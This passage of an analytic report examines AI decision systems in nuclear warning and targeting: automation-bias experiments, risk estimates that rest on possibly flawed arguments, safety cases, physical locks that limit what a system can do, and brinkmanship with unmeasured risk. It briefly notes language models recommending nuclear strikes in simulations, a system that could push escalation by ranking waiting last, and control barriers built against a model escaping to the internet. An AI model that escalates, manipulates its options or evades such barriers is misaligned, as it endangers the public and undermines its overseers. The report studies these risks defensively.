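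This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically approve whatever a machine proposes, but weaker evidence that they judged the machine badly. A lower approval rate is a mistake only if the AI's targets were as good as the human officers', and participants may have had good reason to be more careful with an unfamiliar source. They could also have trusted both sources too much, and the human one slightly more.

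The trust that senior American officers report also depends on the system. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in AI in randomly varied scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise AI and 0.59 for the least precise. Lushenko presents this as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenarios describe an army using new AI technology in a large war, and the officers didn't have to accept or reject any recommendation. They also learned each system's precision from the scenario, but nobody could tell them its precision in a real crisis.

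People may also ignore a decision system. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that recorded what participants did in realistic simulations. The findings suggest that people don't always take into account the information an AI system gives them.

### From experiments to a warning centre

These results may be compatible. The public found the aircraft task hard and had little at stake, so it was easy to accept help. The Israeli participants had to approve strikes that might kill civilians, and they could avoid that risk by saying no. If distrust grows with the expected harm, officers might be even more sceptical of a machine that recommends a nuclear strike.

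A duty officer who rejects a missile warning prevents a war if the warning is false, but the country could lose its forces or its leaders if the warning is real. Targeting experiments provide little evidence about what people do when both choices could be disastrous and they have only minutes to decide.

The aircraft experiments also asked participants for their own answer before showing them the machine's. A crisis system would usually present its assessment first, and officers would interpret the radar tracks with that assessment in mind. The experiments may therefore underestimate automation bias in systems that work this way.

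Evidence from real operations is disputed. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cites investigative reports that humans checked targets for less than a minute. According to NZ Herald, one of the systems, Lavender, estimates, as a percentage, how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They believe its use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

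If so, the important decision about trust came before any operator looked at a target. An experiment on individual soldiers would miss this, because a soldier who follows an order to accept every score above a threshold may have no bias. RUSI also lists fatigue and pressure to approve many targets as likely reasons for quick checks, and an experiment with rested volunteers would miss those too.

None of these experiments tests trust in a system whose reliability nobody has measured in the conditions that matter. The "still undergoing testing" description comes closest, but it implies that someone is measuring the system's reliability and will eventually know it. A warning system can have years of good test results and still have no record in a nuclear crisis. Researchers could study this by giving officers a system that is right in hundreds of routine cases, then switching to unfamiliar cases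 in which it is often wrong. They could tell only half of the officers that the system had never been tested on such cases, and see whether those officers checked it more.

Trust can be justified when a system's record comes from the conditions in which it is trusted. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The computer handles the launch better than the pilots do, and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. The Navy can learn this from ordinary launches because it trusts the computer in a situation that occurs all the time.

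### Training and explanations

Most of these researchers recommend training. Kahn argues that simply putting a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, but that testing, doctrine and training let militaries control how people use a system. The West Point results are encouraging, although Kahn and colleagues can't show that training caused them. The cadets were volunteers from one course, and they knew more about AI than the public respondents, who had taken the survey three years earlier. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the study, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*).

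An hour-long course on AI could do harm by moving officers from too little trust to too much. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a middling background in AI relied on it most. But the survey compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course, so this is only a possibility.

Practice at the task itself seems more promising. Most of the cadets' estimated advantage came from recognising aircraft, so officers who regularly interpret raw satellite and radar data may catch more errors than officers who only attend lectures on automation bias. Automation can weaken this skill in people who don't practise it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice led to inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the plane, a situation that automation had made rare.

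An operator could also copy the aircraft experiments and have officers record their own assessment before they see the system's. The operator could then see from the records where the two disagree and how often officers give up a correct judgement. This takes time, which may be acceptable for a targeting list but not for a missile that will land in ten minutes. It also can't help when the officers and the system start from the same false data.

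Even the best training can't teach officers how often a system fails in crises if nobody has measured it. If a system fails once in 10,000 test cases but once in ten crisis cases, officers who have learned to trust it exactly as much as its tests justify will trust it far too much in a crisis. Instructors can warn them that the crisis failure rate is unknown, but can't tell them how much less to trust the system.

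Explanations have a similar problem. In the Israeli study, more detailed information eliminated the gap in approval between AI and human intelligence, and according to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations. But higher approval isn't necessarily an improvement. If 10 of a system's 100 recommendations are wrong, higher approval could mean that people accept more of those 10.

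| | Right recommendations approved | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 63 of 90 | 7 of 10 |
| Explanations raise trust equally | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 |
| Explanations help officers tell them apart | 81 of 90 | 3 of 10 |

When explanations raise trust in good and bad recommendations equally, officers reject fewer good ones, but the share of bad ones they reject falls from 30% to 10%. An experimenter who measured only overall approval could mistake this for success. To find out whether explanations help, the experimenter has to include recommendations known to be wrong and count how many the officers approve.

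Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best designs encourage people to verify an output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. If decoys have fooled both the radar and the satellite, a system might display the explanation that two independent sensors agree. Officers would find that convincing and be less likely to catch the error. A display showing when each sensor last worked properly would at least give them something to check.

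## Can any number be defended when the evidence runs out?

Suppose a ministry's analysts combine their tests, simulated crises and records of old alarms, and report that a new warning system has a 1 in a million chance of escalating in a crisis. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), such a figure is only the chance of disaster if the reasoning behind it is sound. If X stands for escalation and A for a sound argument, the chance that matters to the minister is

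P(X) = P(X, if A) × P(A) + P(X, if not A) × P(not A)

Say there is a 1% chance that the analysts' argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of escalation if it does. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The total is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw, so running ten times as many tests of the same kind would hardly change it. The possible flaw would affect a less ambitious estimate much less. If the analysts had reported 1 in 100, the total would still have been 1 in 100.

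Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw in an estimate could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. But when the estimate is 1 in a million, the true risk can be lower by at most 1 in a million, while it could be higher by much more.

### How often careful arguments are wrong

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of medical journals which suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

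Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. Before the RHIC, an American particle accelerator, began operating, physicists estimated that it had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. An argument about a crisis system could easily have 30 steps, and if each is 99% likely to be sound, there is a 26% chance that at least one isn't.

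Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the calculation, the model and the background theory. For a decision system, a bug in the program that grades the outputs is a calculation error, and a simulator in which hotlines never fail is a bad model. The theory includes the belief that behaviour in simulated crises is a guide to behaviour in real ones. Repeating the calculation can expose the bug but not a flaw in the model or the theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics and knew what was at stake, but they expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

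*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below 1 in 10^40 that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the analysis must be far greater than that, even if the collider is safe.

### Is the risk given a flaw just a guess?

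The weakest number in the ministry's calculation is the 1% chance of escalation if the argument is flawed. Nobody has measured it, and the total depends almost entirely on it.

| Chance of escalation if the argument is flawed | Total, with a 1% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 1 in 100 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.01% | about 1 in 500,000 |

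A critic can fairly say that 1 in 10,000 is therefore not a measurement. But rejecting the guess leaves a total that could be anywhere from about 1 in a million to 1 in 100, so it doesn't restore the original estimate of 1 in a million. To defend even 1 in 500,000, the ministry would have to show that the system escalates in at most 1 of every 10,000 crises when the main argument for its safety is wrong.

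Sometimes that is reasonable. The RHIC argument did turn out to have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the accelerator had been running for five years. The argument relied on the Earth having survived so far, which is biased evidence in the same way as the years without an accidental nuclear war. Their corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original one, so a flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion.

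Ord and colleagues also explain that their reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, because there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to. But there is an obvious way for a warning system to start a war, and language models have recommended nuclear strikes in several simulations, so a ministry that puts the risk given a flaw at 1 in 10,000 needs a good reason for that number.

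The best reason would be a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. With the 1% risk of escalation if both fail, the total falls to about 2 in a million. The collider's safety analysis similarly argued that black holes would decay, that stable ones could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics suggests they couldn't do, and that the survival of certain dense stars ruled out the remaining dangerous cases. But two studies of a crisis system that use the same simulator aren't independent, because an unrealistic simulator would make both unreliable.

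In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends reporting ignorance separately instead of guessing. His example is a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so what he calls the Belief in a star is one in six. Up to four sides could have one, so its Plausibility is four in six. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability at one in three.

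An operator could do the same with types of crisis. Suppose there are 100 equally common types, and a system with no randomness escalates in one of them, behaves well in 79 and hasn't been tested on the other 20. The Belief in escalation is 1%, the Plausibility is 21%, and the usual estimate, from the tested types alone, is 1.25%. A minister who hears only the last figure won't know that a fifth of the possible crises are untested. The drawback is that a very new system and its competitor may both have a Plausibility near 100%, which doesn't help in choosing between them.

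### The Space Shuttle estimates

The Space Shuttle is a rare case in which official estimates can be checked. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the shuttle Challenger, reported that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA would expect to lose one shuttle in almost three centuries of daily launches.

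NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million at the managers' estimated rate and 39% at the engineers' rate.

The flight record could not have settled the dispute beforehand. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before the Challenger disaster, and the zero-failure bound still allowed a risk of up to 12% per flight. A fleet with a 1 in 100 risk would get through 24 flights 79% of the time, so the clean record was only weak evidence against the engineers' estimate.

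*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. They did have signs of trouble, because seals on the booster rockets had come back partly burned from earlier flights, but managers took the safe returns as reassurance. An operator could make the same mistake with a decision system that often comes close to recommending a strike but has never done so.

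This case shows that an organisation with skilled engineers and a strong interest in safety can believe a number with almost no evidence behind it. It doesn't show that official estimates are usually a thousand times too low, since it is only one case and is famous partly because the managers were so wrong.

### Breaking the risk into parts

Nuclear plants and space agencies use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely accidents are when they have rarely or never seen them. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, trace what would have to fail next, and combine the probabilities along each path. Barrett and colleagues built their model of false alarms this way.

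For the warning system, one path might begin with an enemy's decoys. Suppose they feed the system false data in 10% of crises, and officers miss 90% of the errors that result. If s is the chance that the system recommends a strike on such data, then

risk per crisis from decoys = 0.1 × s × 0.9 = 0.09 × s

If s could be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, the risk lies between 1 in 11,000 and 1 in 22. That range is too wide to show that the system is safe. But a new sensor that halved the number of crises with false data would halve this part of the risk whatever s is, so the assessment can still help the ministry decide what to buy.

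The method works well for parts with long service records, such as radars and communication lines, but it has to treat a learned system as a single component whose failure probability is unknown. The list of paths may also omit something like the reflected sunlight that probably caused Oko's false alarm in 1983. *Dark Speculation* (2025) treats this as the central difficulty with advanced AI, since nobody can list all the relevant events, let alone assign them probabilities. It proposes systematically inventing disaster scenarios and estimating their probability and cost in separate exercises.

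Where data is missing, the analysts can use structured expert judgement. In the version developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts give ranges for the quantity of interest and for several test quantities whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts whose ranges for the test quantities were accurate and narrow get more weight.

An operator could ask experts to predict how many unnecessary alerts a new version will raise in 1,000 simulated crises, and check their answers the same week. This would expose experts who are overconfident or don't know the system. But an expert who predicts alerts well may still know nothing about how the system behaves in a nuclear war, and nobody can test them on that.

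Without such checks, experts' estimates can differ enormously. Lohn cites a study in which a group concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. The average would be a number neither group believes. If experts disagreed this much about a crisis system, finding the step they disagree about would be more useful, such as how often false data reaches the system or how officers react to it.

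### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones, and explains why the evidence supports each.

The main claim for the warning system might be that it won't start an unintended war. One supporting claim could be that it escalates in fewer than 1 in 10,000 test crises, with 30,000 test runs without escalation as evidence. The case would also need a claim that real crises resemble the tests, and the ministry would have much less evidence for that. Writing out the full argument exposes this gap, which a report can hide by giving only the 1 in 10,000 figure.

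AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases alongside reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. These cases cover OpenAI's models and how the company handles them, so a ministry that builds a decision system on such a model would need another case for its own prompts, data feeds and officers.

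Feakins and colleagues think the safety cases researchers have sketched so far for advanced AI use the name but leave out much of the method. Most are arguments, made at release, that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout its design, and firing birds into it is one check among many. By that standard, a case for a crisis system should begin with how the developer trained it, including whether training rewarded winning simulated wars, and should continue until the operator retires it.

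This is good advice, but it can't close the whole gap. Developers know much less about how a training choice affects what a model will recommend in a war than engineers know about how a turbine blade's shape affects its strength, so a model's development history supports weaker conclusions.

A safety case, written by a contractor who wants the contract, can also become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team estimate the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each repeatedly criticising the other's work. For AI near nuclear systems, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review, audit logs and stricter approval for more dangerous uses. The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes that fail-safe reviews,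 which are periodic independent checks of nuclear systems against accidental or unauthorised use, also cover AI.

### A rough number or no number

Some analysts would rather have no probability than an unreliable one. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction through AI is too unlike past events for anyone to estimate its probability from history, and that no theory exists from which to calculate it. On this view, a figure with neither basis lacks the justification a government owes its citizens. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* similarly argues that someone's personal probability of doom is structurally different from the chance that a bridge will collapse.

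*A case for nuanced risk assessment* defends using probabilities even for events without a clear precedent, including nuclear escalation. "Unlikely" may mean 20% to one official and 1 in 10,000 to another, and they may agree on a policy without noticing the difference. Numbers also make it possible to see when somebody has changed their mind and to check whose forecasts are accurate.

The last advantage is small here. If a crisis occurs once every five years, an analyst who says 1 in 1,000 and one who says 1 in 100,000 will probably not learn during their careers who was right. But lack of precedent is also a weaker objection to an estimate for a crisis system than to one for human extinction. An operator can measure how the system responds to a fixed scenario, how often officers consult it and how many planted errors they catch. Only some of the factors in the calculation are guesses, and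 writing it out shows which ones.

The ministry can't avoid a judgement by refusing to write one down, because if it installs the system, it is acting as if the risk were acceptable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues more generally that when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities.

A rough estimate can justify rejecting a system much more easily than approving one. If a system escalates in 5 of 100 plausible test crises, the ministry can reject it without knowing whether the true rate is 2% or 20%. To approve a system because its risk is 1 in a million, the ministry has to be right about every step of the argument. It needs far less evidence to defend "probably below 1 in 100", but that may not be good enough for a system that might start a nuclear war.

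### One in a billion for warheads

In 1968 Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official for atomic energy, set numerical limits on a closely related danger, accidental nuclear detonation. Engineers still call these limits the Walske criteria. The chance of detonation must be below one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, such as storage and transport, and below one in a million in an accident, such as a fire or a plane crash.

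Nobody tested a billion warheads, so engineers defend the figures mainly through the design. In modern warheads, strong switches keep electrical energy away from the detonators unless they receive a specific signal that a fire or short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. Other parts are deliberately weak, so that a fire destroys them and disables the warhead before the switches fail. Engineers can test these parts separately by heating, crushing and electrifying them, and the laws of physics they rely on are the same in a war. Ord and colleagues' argument still applies, so one in a billion is better understood as a design requirement than as the known risk. But the argument for that figure is much shorter and easier to test than any argument about a learned system's judgement.

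The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dated its latest revision to January 2023. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in July.

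The Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt. Systems must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and must stop or ask the operator if they can't complete an attack as intended. After a system is changed, testers have to confirm that its safety features still work. The directive sets no maximum acceptable failure rate, so if two officials read the same test results and one put the risk at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 10,000, they couldn't use the directive to decide whether either risk was low enough.

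One good reason to leave the number out is that the failure probability of a software function is so hard to determine. For that reason, the Pentagon's 2012 system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, has numerical probability levels for hardware but sorts software by how much control it has over a hazard. Software with more control needs more rigorous development and testing. Setting a limit of one in a billion for a learned system would probably lead contractors to produce an elaborate calculation that nobody could check. A limit of 1 in 1,000 on a published set of simulated crises would be checkable, but officials might come to treat it as the risk in a real war.

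### Limiting what the system can do

An operator can avoid much of this problem by making safety depend on something simpler than the system's judgement. Suppose the system can reach weapons only through a lock designed to block any launch order without a valid code, and it has no access to the codes. If the lock lets through at most 1 in 100,000 unauthorised orders, that limit holds even if the system tries to launch in every crisis, so the operator doesn't need to know its escalation probability.

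The lock is also much easier to test. If it blocks 300,000 test orders without a failure, the zero-failure bound supports that rate with 95% confidence. At one order per second, the test takes three and a half days. The lock checks a code and doesn't interpret the crisis, so its behaviour shouldn't depend on whether the hotline is silent or satellite coverage is lost.

OpenAI relies partly on barriers of this kind. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company trains its models without an internet connection, automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Anyone can check the 35-second limit by timing a halt, without understanding the model. The monitoring is also sensible, because testing a barrier with random faults doesn't show whether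 it will hold against software that looks for a way around it.

A lock has to open when the president orders a launch, so somebody must hold the codes. If the system only advises, its errors reach the weapons through that person. An officer or president who believes a false warning will enter a valid code, and the lock will open as designed.

The operator can still bar the system from recommending nuclear strikes, or require every list of options to include waiting. A short program can check that "wait" is on the list, and testers can verify that program. But the system could still encourage escalation by ranking waiting last and adding that the country's missiles will be destroyed within eight minutes.

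The operator could go further and forbid all recommendations, so that the system reports only what the sensors show. This would remove some of the system's influence, but also much of the reason for buying it. The most dangerous error would remain, because a false report that 200 missiles are on their way can start a war even without a recommendation.

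## What happens when a state makes threats with a risk it cannot measure?

Locks and bans on recommendations suit a government that wants as little risk as possible, but one that wants to frighten a rival may choose to leave some in place. When two states can destroy each other, carrying out a nuclear threat would be suicidal, so each can assume that the other is bluffing.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) suggested a way around this. A government making a threat normally has to say "we will act". Saying "we may act" admits that the decision is still open, and the rival can guess how a sane government would decide. But "we may" can work if the government doesn't fully control the final decision. If the United States had sent an armoured column to Berlin, a false alarm or a panicking officer might have started a war that neither Washington nor Moscow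 wanted. The threat could work if Moscow believed that the two governments might fail to avoid war, even if it doubted that the Americans would choose to start one.

Schelling lists accidents, third parties and "imperfection in the machinery of decision" among the sources of chance. A decision system that sometimes escalates when it shouldn't would be such an imperfection.

In one of his examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on the driver. The driver accelerates until both are in danger of dying in a crash, and demands that the hitchhiker throw the gun out of the window. The crash may come before the hitchhiker has time to obey, so the driver needs a speed that is frightening but survivable for a minute or so. A driver can judge that speed with a speedometer and years of experience on the road, but the operator of a decision system that has never been through a real crisis has nothing comparable.

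### What each side knows about the risk

Schelling isn't consistent about whether the two sides know the size of the risk. His ideal device is a black box with a roulette wheel inside. Each day it has a fixed chance of starting a total war, "numerically specified and known to the Russians", and nobody can stop it until the rival gives in. Two pages later, he compares the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom. Neither the people on the slope nor the onlookers can be sure how great the risk is.

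An untested decision system is much more like the slope. Its operator could announce a probability, but Schelling points out that a government can't raise the risk of war by declaring that it was 2% yesterday and is 7% today. It has to do something that makes both sides less sure they can keep control.

*Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) describes a crisis as a kind of auction in which states bid up a shared risk until one backs down or events get out of control. A state's resolve is the highest risk of a nuclear strike that it will run in order to prevail. If both states know which is more resolute, the less resolute one never starts a crisis, because it would run a risk only to back down. Crises happen when each state thinks it may be the more resolute one.

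This can happen without anyone being reckless. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's finding that leading officials in the Cuban missile crisis thought nuclear war could come without either side deliberately choosing it, and accepted some risk of that. They were more reluctant to back down than to go on, though they were reluctant to do either.

In Powell's account, the states are unsure of each other's resolve but know how much risk they are running. Suppose that one state will accept a risk of up to 0.1% and its rival up to 0.2%, but the first underestimates the risk from its own decision system tenfold. The rival, whose estimate is correct, backs down when the true risk reaches 0.2%. The first state wins despite being less resolute, because it believes the risk is only 0.02% and would have continued until the true risk reached 1%.

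If a threat of unknown risk succeeded, the state's leaders would probably credit their own firmness and try it again. Schelling warns against learning from such a success, since someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has little reason to think the game is safe.

Later models include conventional forces. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell (2015) adds a trade-off between military power and risk, and finds that a challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. In the model in *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a conventional war over an asset may escalate by accident into a nuclear one. A government that hasn't measured how likely its decision system is to escalate would find it hard to weigh power against risk, because it couldn't tell how much risk it was adding by sending another division.

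### When is the risk worth running?

Suppose that prevailing is worth 1 to the operator, backing down is worth 0 and disaster costs 999. The rival always gives in unless disaster comes first. If r is the chance that disaster comes first, the average value of making the threat is

(1 − r) × 1 − r × 999 = 1 − 1,000 × r

The threat is worth making only if r is below 0.1%. This limit is the operator's resolve in Powell's sense. Schelling derives the same kind of limit for threats that may be carried out by accident.

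Now suppose the operator doesn't know r. Its analysts give a 90% chance to a risk of 0.01% and a 10% chance to a risk of 1%. The average is

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.109%

The threat is therefore a mistake, even though the most likely value of the risk is a tenth of the limit. As with other very small estimates, most of the average risk comes from the chance that the low estimate is wrong.

If the analysts had given the higher risk a 9% chance instead of 10%, the average risk would have been 0.099% and the threat would have been just worth making. Nobody can judge an untested system precisely enough to choose between 9% and 10%. Making the threat once without escalation would lower the chance of the higher risk only from 10% to 9.9%. Three hundred test crises without escalation would lower it to about 0.6%, but only if the tests were independent and resembled real crises.

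The model leaves out a lot. If the rival gives in only half the time and the operator backs down otherwise, the limit falls to about 0.05%. If backing down is a humiliation that hurts the operator as much as prevailing helps it, the limit rises to 0.2%. The figure of 999 is also invented, and a government that considers nuclear war a million times worse than losing the dispute could accept a risk of only about one in a million.

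The total risk also grows while the rival decides whether to give in. With the figures used earlier, a system that makes about three decisions an hour, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophic action, reaches a total risk of 0.1% in about a day and a half if nobody checks its output. The rival's cabinet might need longer than that to agree to surrender.

The rival may also have a decision system. If each side's system adds a risk of 0.08%, each government can truthfully say its own is below the limit, but the two systems together create a risk of 0.16%.

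Perhaps the most serious omission is the possibility that r depends on the threat. A frightened rival puts its forces on alert and jams radars, so an estimate made before the threat may not apply after it.

A safer system wouldn't necessarily make threats safer. An operator willing to accept a total risk of 0.1% could keep up a threat ten times as long if its engineers cut the daily risk to a tenth, and the total risk would be the same. Powell similarly concludes that missile defences, unless extremely effective, are likely to raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States, because a better-protected country presses its interests harder.

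### What does the rival gain by giving in?

This section has so far assumed that the rival gives in automatically. In Schelling's analysis, the rival gives in only if holding out is dangerous enough. But if the system might start a war by accident even after the rival gives in, giving in does not remove all of the danger. Schelling counts this remaining risk as a drawback for the side making the threat but leaves it out of the rival's calculation.

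It belongs there as well. Let h be the chance of war if the rival holds out, and a the share of that risk that remains if it gives in. Suppose the rival's stakes mirror the operator's, so that it gains 1 by holding out successfully, gets 0 by giving in and loses 999 in a war. Then

the rival gives in if h > 1 / (1 + 999 × (1 − a))

the operator can afford the threat if a × h < 0.1%

| Share of the risk that remains if the rival gives in | Lowest risk that makes the rival give in | Highest risk the operator can afford |
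|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 60% | 0.25% | 0.17% |

In the last row, no level of risk works, because any risk high enough to make the rival give in is too high for the operator. With these stakes, the threat can benefit the operator only if the rival's giving in removes at least about half of the danger.

Some failures of a decision system become less likely if the rival gives in. A system that recommends ever larger strikes as the fighting goes on becomes less dangerous when the fighting stops. But a system that mistakes a research rocket or sunlit clouds for an attack may do so just as easily after the rival has withdrawn. An operator who doesn't know why its system would escalate can't tell the rival how much giving in would reduce the risk.

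### British politicians and an automated Russian threat

No state has openly made a threat that depends on a learned system, so the best evidence comes from surveys. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports three experiments in Britain, with 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of parliament in October 2024.

In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Everyone first read a version in which the warning doesn't mention nuclear weapons, then one in which Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. There were two versions of the nuclear threat. Either Putin would control the launch or an AI system would launch automatically,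 and British and American intelligence confirmed that the order was real. Members of the public saw one of these two versions, while the MPs saw both in random order.

In the first experiment, spelling out the nuclear threat increased the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line (from 35% to 56%) and reduced support for crossing it (from 54% to 45%).

The evidence on automation is weaker, and Schwartz and Horowitz call it "somewhat inconsistent". In the first experiment, people who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. Of those who read about the automated system, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11% of the other group. But they had read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. When the researchers removed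 that wording for the second experiment, participants still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The MPs showed the opposite pattern.

| Average answer from MPs | Vague threat | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
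| Reluctance to cross the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental use if NATO does not cross it | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation did not significantly change how likely the MPs thought a nuclear strike was, but it made them about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. The later summary by Schwartz and Horowitz doesn't separate the MPs from the public, so it gives the impression that both groups showed both effects.

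In the first experiment, automation raised the public's estimate of the likelihood of accidental nuclear use by more than 13 points, but it did not significantly change the MPs' estimate. Schwartz and Horowitz think politicians may be more confident than the public that a government would test such a system before switching it on.

By the MPs' estimates, obeying an automated threat would reduce the chance of nuclear use only from 39% to 28%, a reduction of less than a third. If Russia's leaders also thought the chance of an accident was 28%, the break-even formula would justify their threat only if their loss from nuclear disaster would be less than about two and a half times what they stood to gain. People often give large percentages for rare events, so these levels shouldn't be taken literally, but they suggest that many MPs thought giving in would leave them far from safe.

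The experiments also don't test a risk of unknown size. Putin's automated system is supposed to launch whenever it detects NATO missiles or aircraft, so the threat is closer to "we will" than to "we may". *Delegating Destruction*, the published version of the study (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), compares it to throwing the steering wheel out of a car in a game of chicken. Nobody has asked MPs about a different kind of threat, in which a system may or may not escalate for reasons its owner can't explain.

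Even so, a government could read these results as a reason to automate. Horowitz expects the states least sure they could retaliate after a first strike to take the most dangerous risks with AI. These states may also be the least able to test a system properly.

### Reasons not to measure

In the break-even model, a reliable measurement of the risk would be worth about four fifths of the prize to the operator. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01%, and otherwise it is 1%. An operator that could find out which was true would make the threat only when the risk was 0.01%, where the threat is worth 0.9 of the prize. The average value would then be 0.81 of the prize, instead of nothing without the measurement.

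That assumes the result stays secret. A rival with the same stakes won't give in to a risk below 0.1%, so the threat would stop working if the rival learned that the true figure was 0.01%. If it learned that the figure was 1%, it might be frightened, but it would also know that the operator was running ten times the risk it could justify, and might wait for the operator to back down. The operator's allies and voters would also question that risk.

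A government may therefore prefer to have no result, and the people involved have further reasons to avoid one. If a minister has already made the threat and the result is bad, the minister must either withdraw the threat in public or leave a written record that they knew about the risk. An engineer whose project depends on the threat has little to gain from a test that might end the project. They can avoid a bad result without lying, by putting the tests off until next year or running the kind of tests that the system is known to pass.

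If someone measures the risk and the result is bad, the government will be tempted to hide it. Schelling doesn't expect governments to advertise how prone they are to false alarms and errors of judgement, even when their strategy depends on that weakness. The Pentagon wanted little publicity for its repairs after the false alarms of 1980, and it wasn't even using those faults as a threat.

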